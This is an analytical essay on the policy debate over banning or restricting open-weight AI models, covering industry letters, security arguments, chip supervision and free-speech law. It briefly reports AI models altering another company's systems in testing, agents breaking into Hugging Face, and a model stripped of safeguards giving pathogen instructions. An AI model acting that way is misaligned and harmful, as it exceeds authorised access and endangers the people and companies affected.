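Few people publicly lead the campaign for limits on open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says some officials lean towards limits because of China, while most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeats an Axios source's claim that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests for both open and closed models.

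MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, makes the fullest case. He opposes banning models just for being open. He argues that every powerful model should face the same tests and that the government should ban those that fail, whichever country they come from. His example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new version from testing. He is right, because a developer can't withdraw a published model after a mistake, as it could a closed one.

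He is less convincing on enforcement. To the objection that only criminals would keep using a banned model, he replies that governments ban guns and illegal images without catching every offender. He also points out that people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of American law. That reach would be enough to keep a banned model out of most American businesses. But someone has to make and transport each gun. Weights are more like illegal images, which survive in many copies despite the bans, except that weights also have lawful uses to weigh against the harm.

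MacCarthy also cites a test in which a researcher asked a Chinese model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model gave instructions, which confirms that the refusals were gone but not that the instructions would work. A ban would be most effective in such a case if officials tested the model before its release, when few people had the file.

### The industry letter

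On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter opposing broad limits on open-weight models. Sharma counted over 230 other signatories by September, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response. It asks for cheaper access to computing power and narrow laws against improper copying of closed models.

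Its economic argument is that open weights let many companies compete and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Smaller companies had made a similar case two days earlier in a letter, cited by the Atlantic Council, from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. The letter reported that nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products, which is good evidence that a hosting ban would be costly, at least for start-ups of this kind.

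The signatories also have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that if many small developers build AI around the world, they will need Nvidia's chips, and that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of the kind of copying that the letter partly defends. The editorial still supports open weights because they prevent one government from switching off another country's AI overnight. It adds that Amodei's preferred remedies favour companies that already own the most computing power.

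Open weights spread control over existing models much more than they spread the ability to make new ones. Chinese models now lead downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security, so many users depend on a few Chinese companies for the next version. Sharma thinks that dependence is shallow today because a ministry can still move to an American model within months. It would deepen if the ministry's engineers, software and fine-tuned models all came to rely on one Chinese model family.

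American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. This would give hosts an alternative to Chinese models without banning any. But the institute admits that there is only a narrow range in which a model is strong enough to compete and still safe enough to publish.

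The letter's security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The best example came that same month, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed services blocked the work, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. Uren quotes the company's account that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

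This is strong evidence that defenders need some model that will not refuse them, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because a closed provider could have given a verified investigator an unfiltered service. However, Hugging Face had no such service when it needed one, and a company handling secret data may not want to send that data to a provider. Hugging Face also had the staff and machines to run a large model, which a small hospital would not have.

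The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison holds for finding faults but not for fixing them. People who use faulty software usually want the repair because the fault puts them at risk, whereas attackers prefer the unsafe model.

### Whether restriction hides the risk

*The Open Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. If governments block open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal copies, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. The authorities would then see less of how people use AI.

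None of the paper's three kinds of evidence tests the claim directly. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that is evasion of chip controls. Hugging Face grew to two million models while open models were legal almost everywhere. The employee survey covered public AI tools, many of which are closed services, and it shows that people ignore bans at work but not how many obey them.

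The argument is strongest against liability for hosts. An American company that hosts GLM-5.3 can log requests, filter answers and close accounts. If it had to drop the model, some of its customers would switch to an American one, and the rest would move to a foreign host or their own servers. The government would lose sight of the users who most wanted to keep the model. A rule that let hosts offer the model if they monitored its use would avoid this and burden legitimate users less.

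The paper proposes supervising the chips. A chip could securely record the training it had done, or run only slowly until its owner proved the work was authorised. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Because the controls would act on the hardware, they could apply to a model whose weights were already public.

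The paper acknowledges that chips now in use were not designed for this and that it poses a risk to civil liberties. Most computers would not have the new hardware for years. Even then, a regime for data centres would miss Muse Glimmer running on a gaming card, unless governments were willing to monitor personal computers. Ansari thinks the nuclear comparison suits training, which needs a few large sites, better than the everyday use of models, which resembles millions of bank payments. Inspectors could plausibly watch the clusters that train the next Kimi, but not everyone who fine-tunes a Kimi model.

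An easier first step for the United States and China could be to agree on tests for dangerous skills in open-weight models and compare results. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that these models suit cooperation between rivals because researchers anywhere can download and test them, so neither government has to trust the other's inspectors. The tests would show what a published model could do, but not what its developer was keeping back. The best time to test is also before publication, when only the developer has the weights and the governments would again have to rely on trust.

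### Free speech

American law may limit what the government can do about published weights. The First Amendment makes prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing, especially hard to justify. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, although they think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves.

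Legal writers disagree about that second point. One article in Lawfare argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Another in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, which would subject restrictions to the strictest review courts apply. The first view seems stronger for the weights themselves, but the second has more force for how people use them, since that includes writing and getting information.

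A court case suggests that whether model weights count as protected speech may depend on the evidence. In February 2026 a federal appeals court considered New Jersey's restrictions on computer files for printing guns. It accepted that code could be protected speech, but found that the company challenging the restrictions had not shown its own code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A developer challenging a ban on its weights might also have to show what they express, which would be difficult because the weights are billions of numbers.

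If a court did find some expression in publishing weights, it might use the test from a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The free-speech organisation FIRE sets out the test in *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* The government must have the power to make the rule, and the rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

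A rule against hosting models that fail a hacking test would have a fair chance, since its purpose would be to prevent break-ins. A ban on all Chinese models would be harder to defend, because it would also cover models that pose little danger, such as those that only translate. If officials justified the ban by pointing to Chinese censorship in the models' answers, they would be admitting that they were concerned with expression.

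Free-speech advocates have also objected to limits on closed models. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the June order a prior restraint or a licensing system, and criticised the government for hiding its reasons. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because it holds whether or not a model counts as speech.

The government faces far less of this when it decides what to install on its own computers. Sharma suspects a true ban on downloads would be unlawful, and thinks this is why Congress has so far limited itself to government purchasing.
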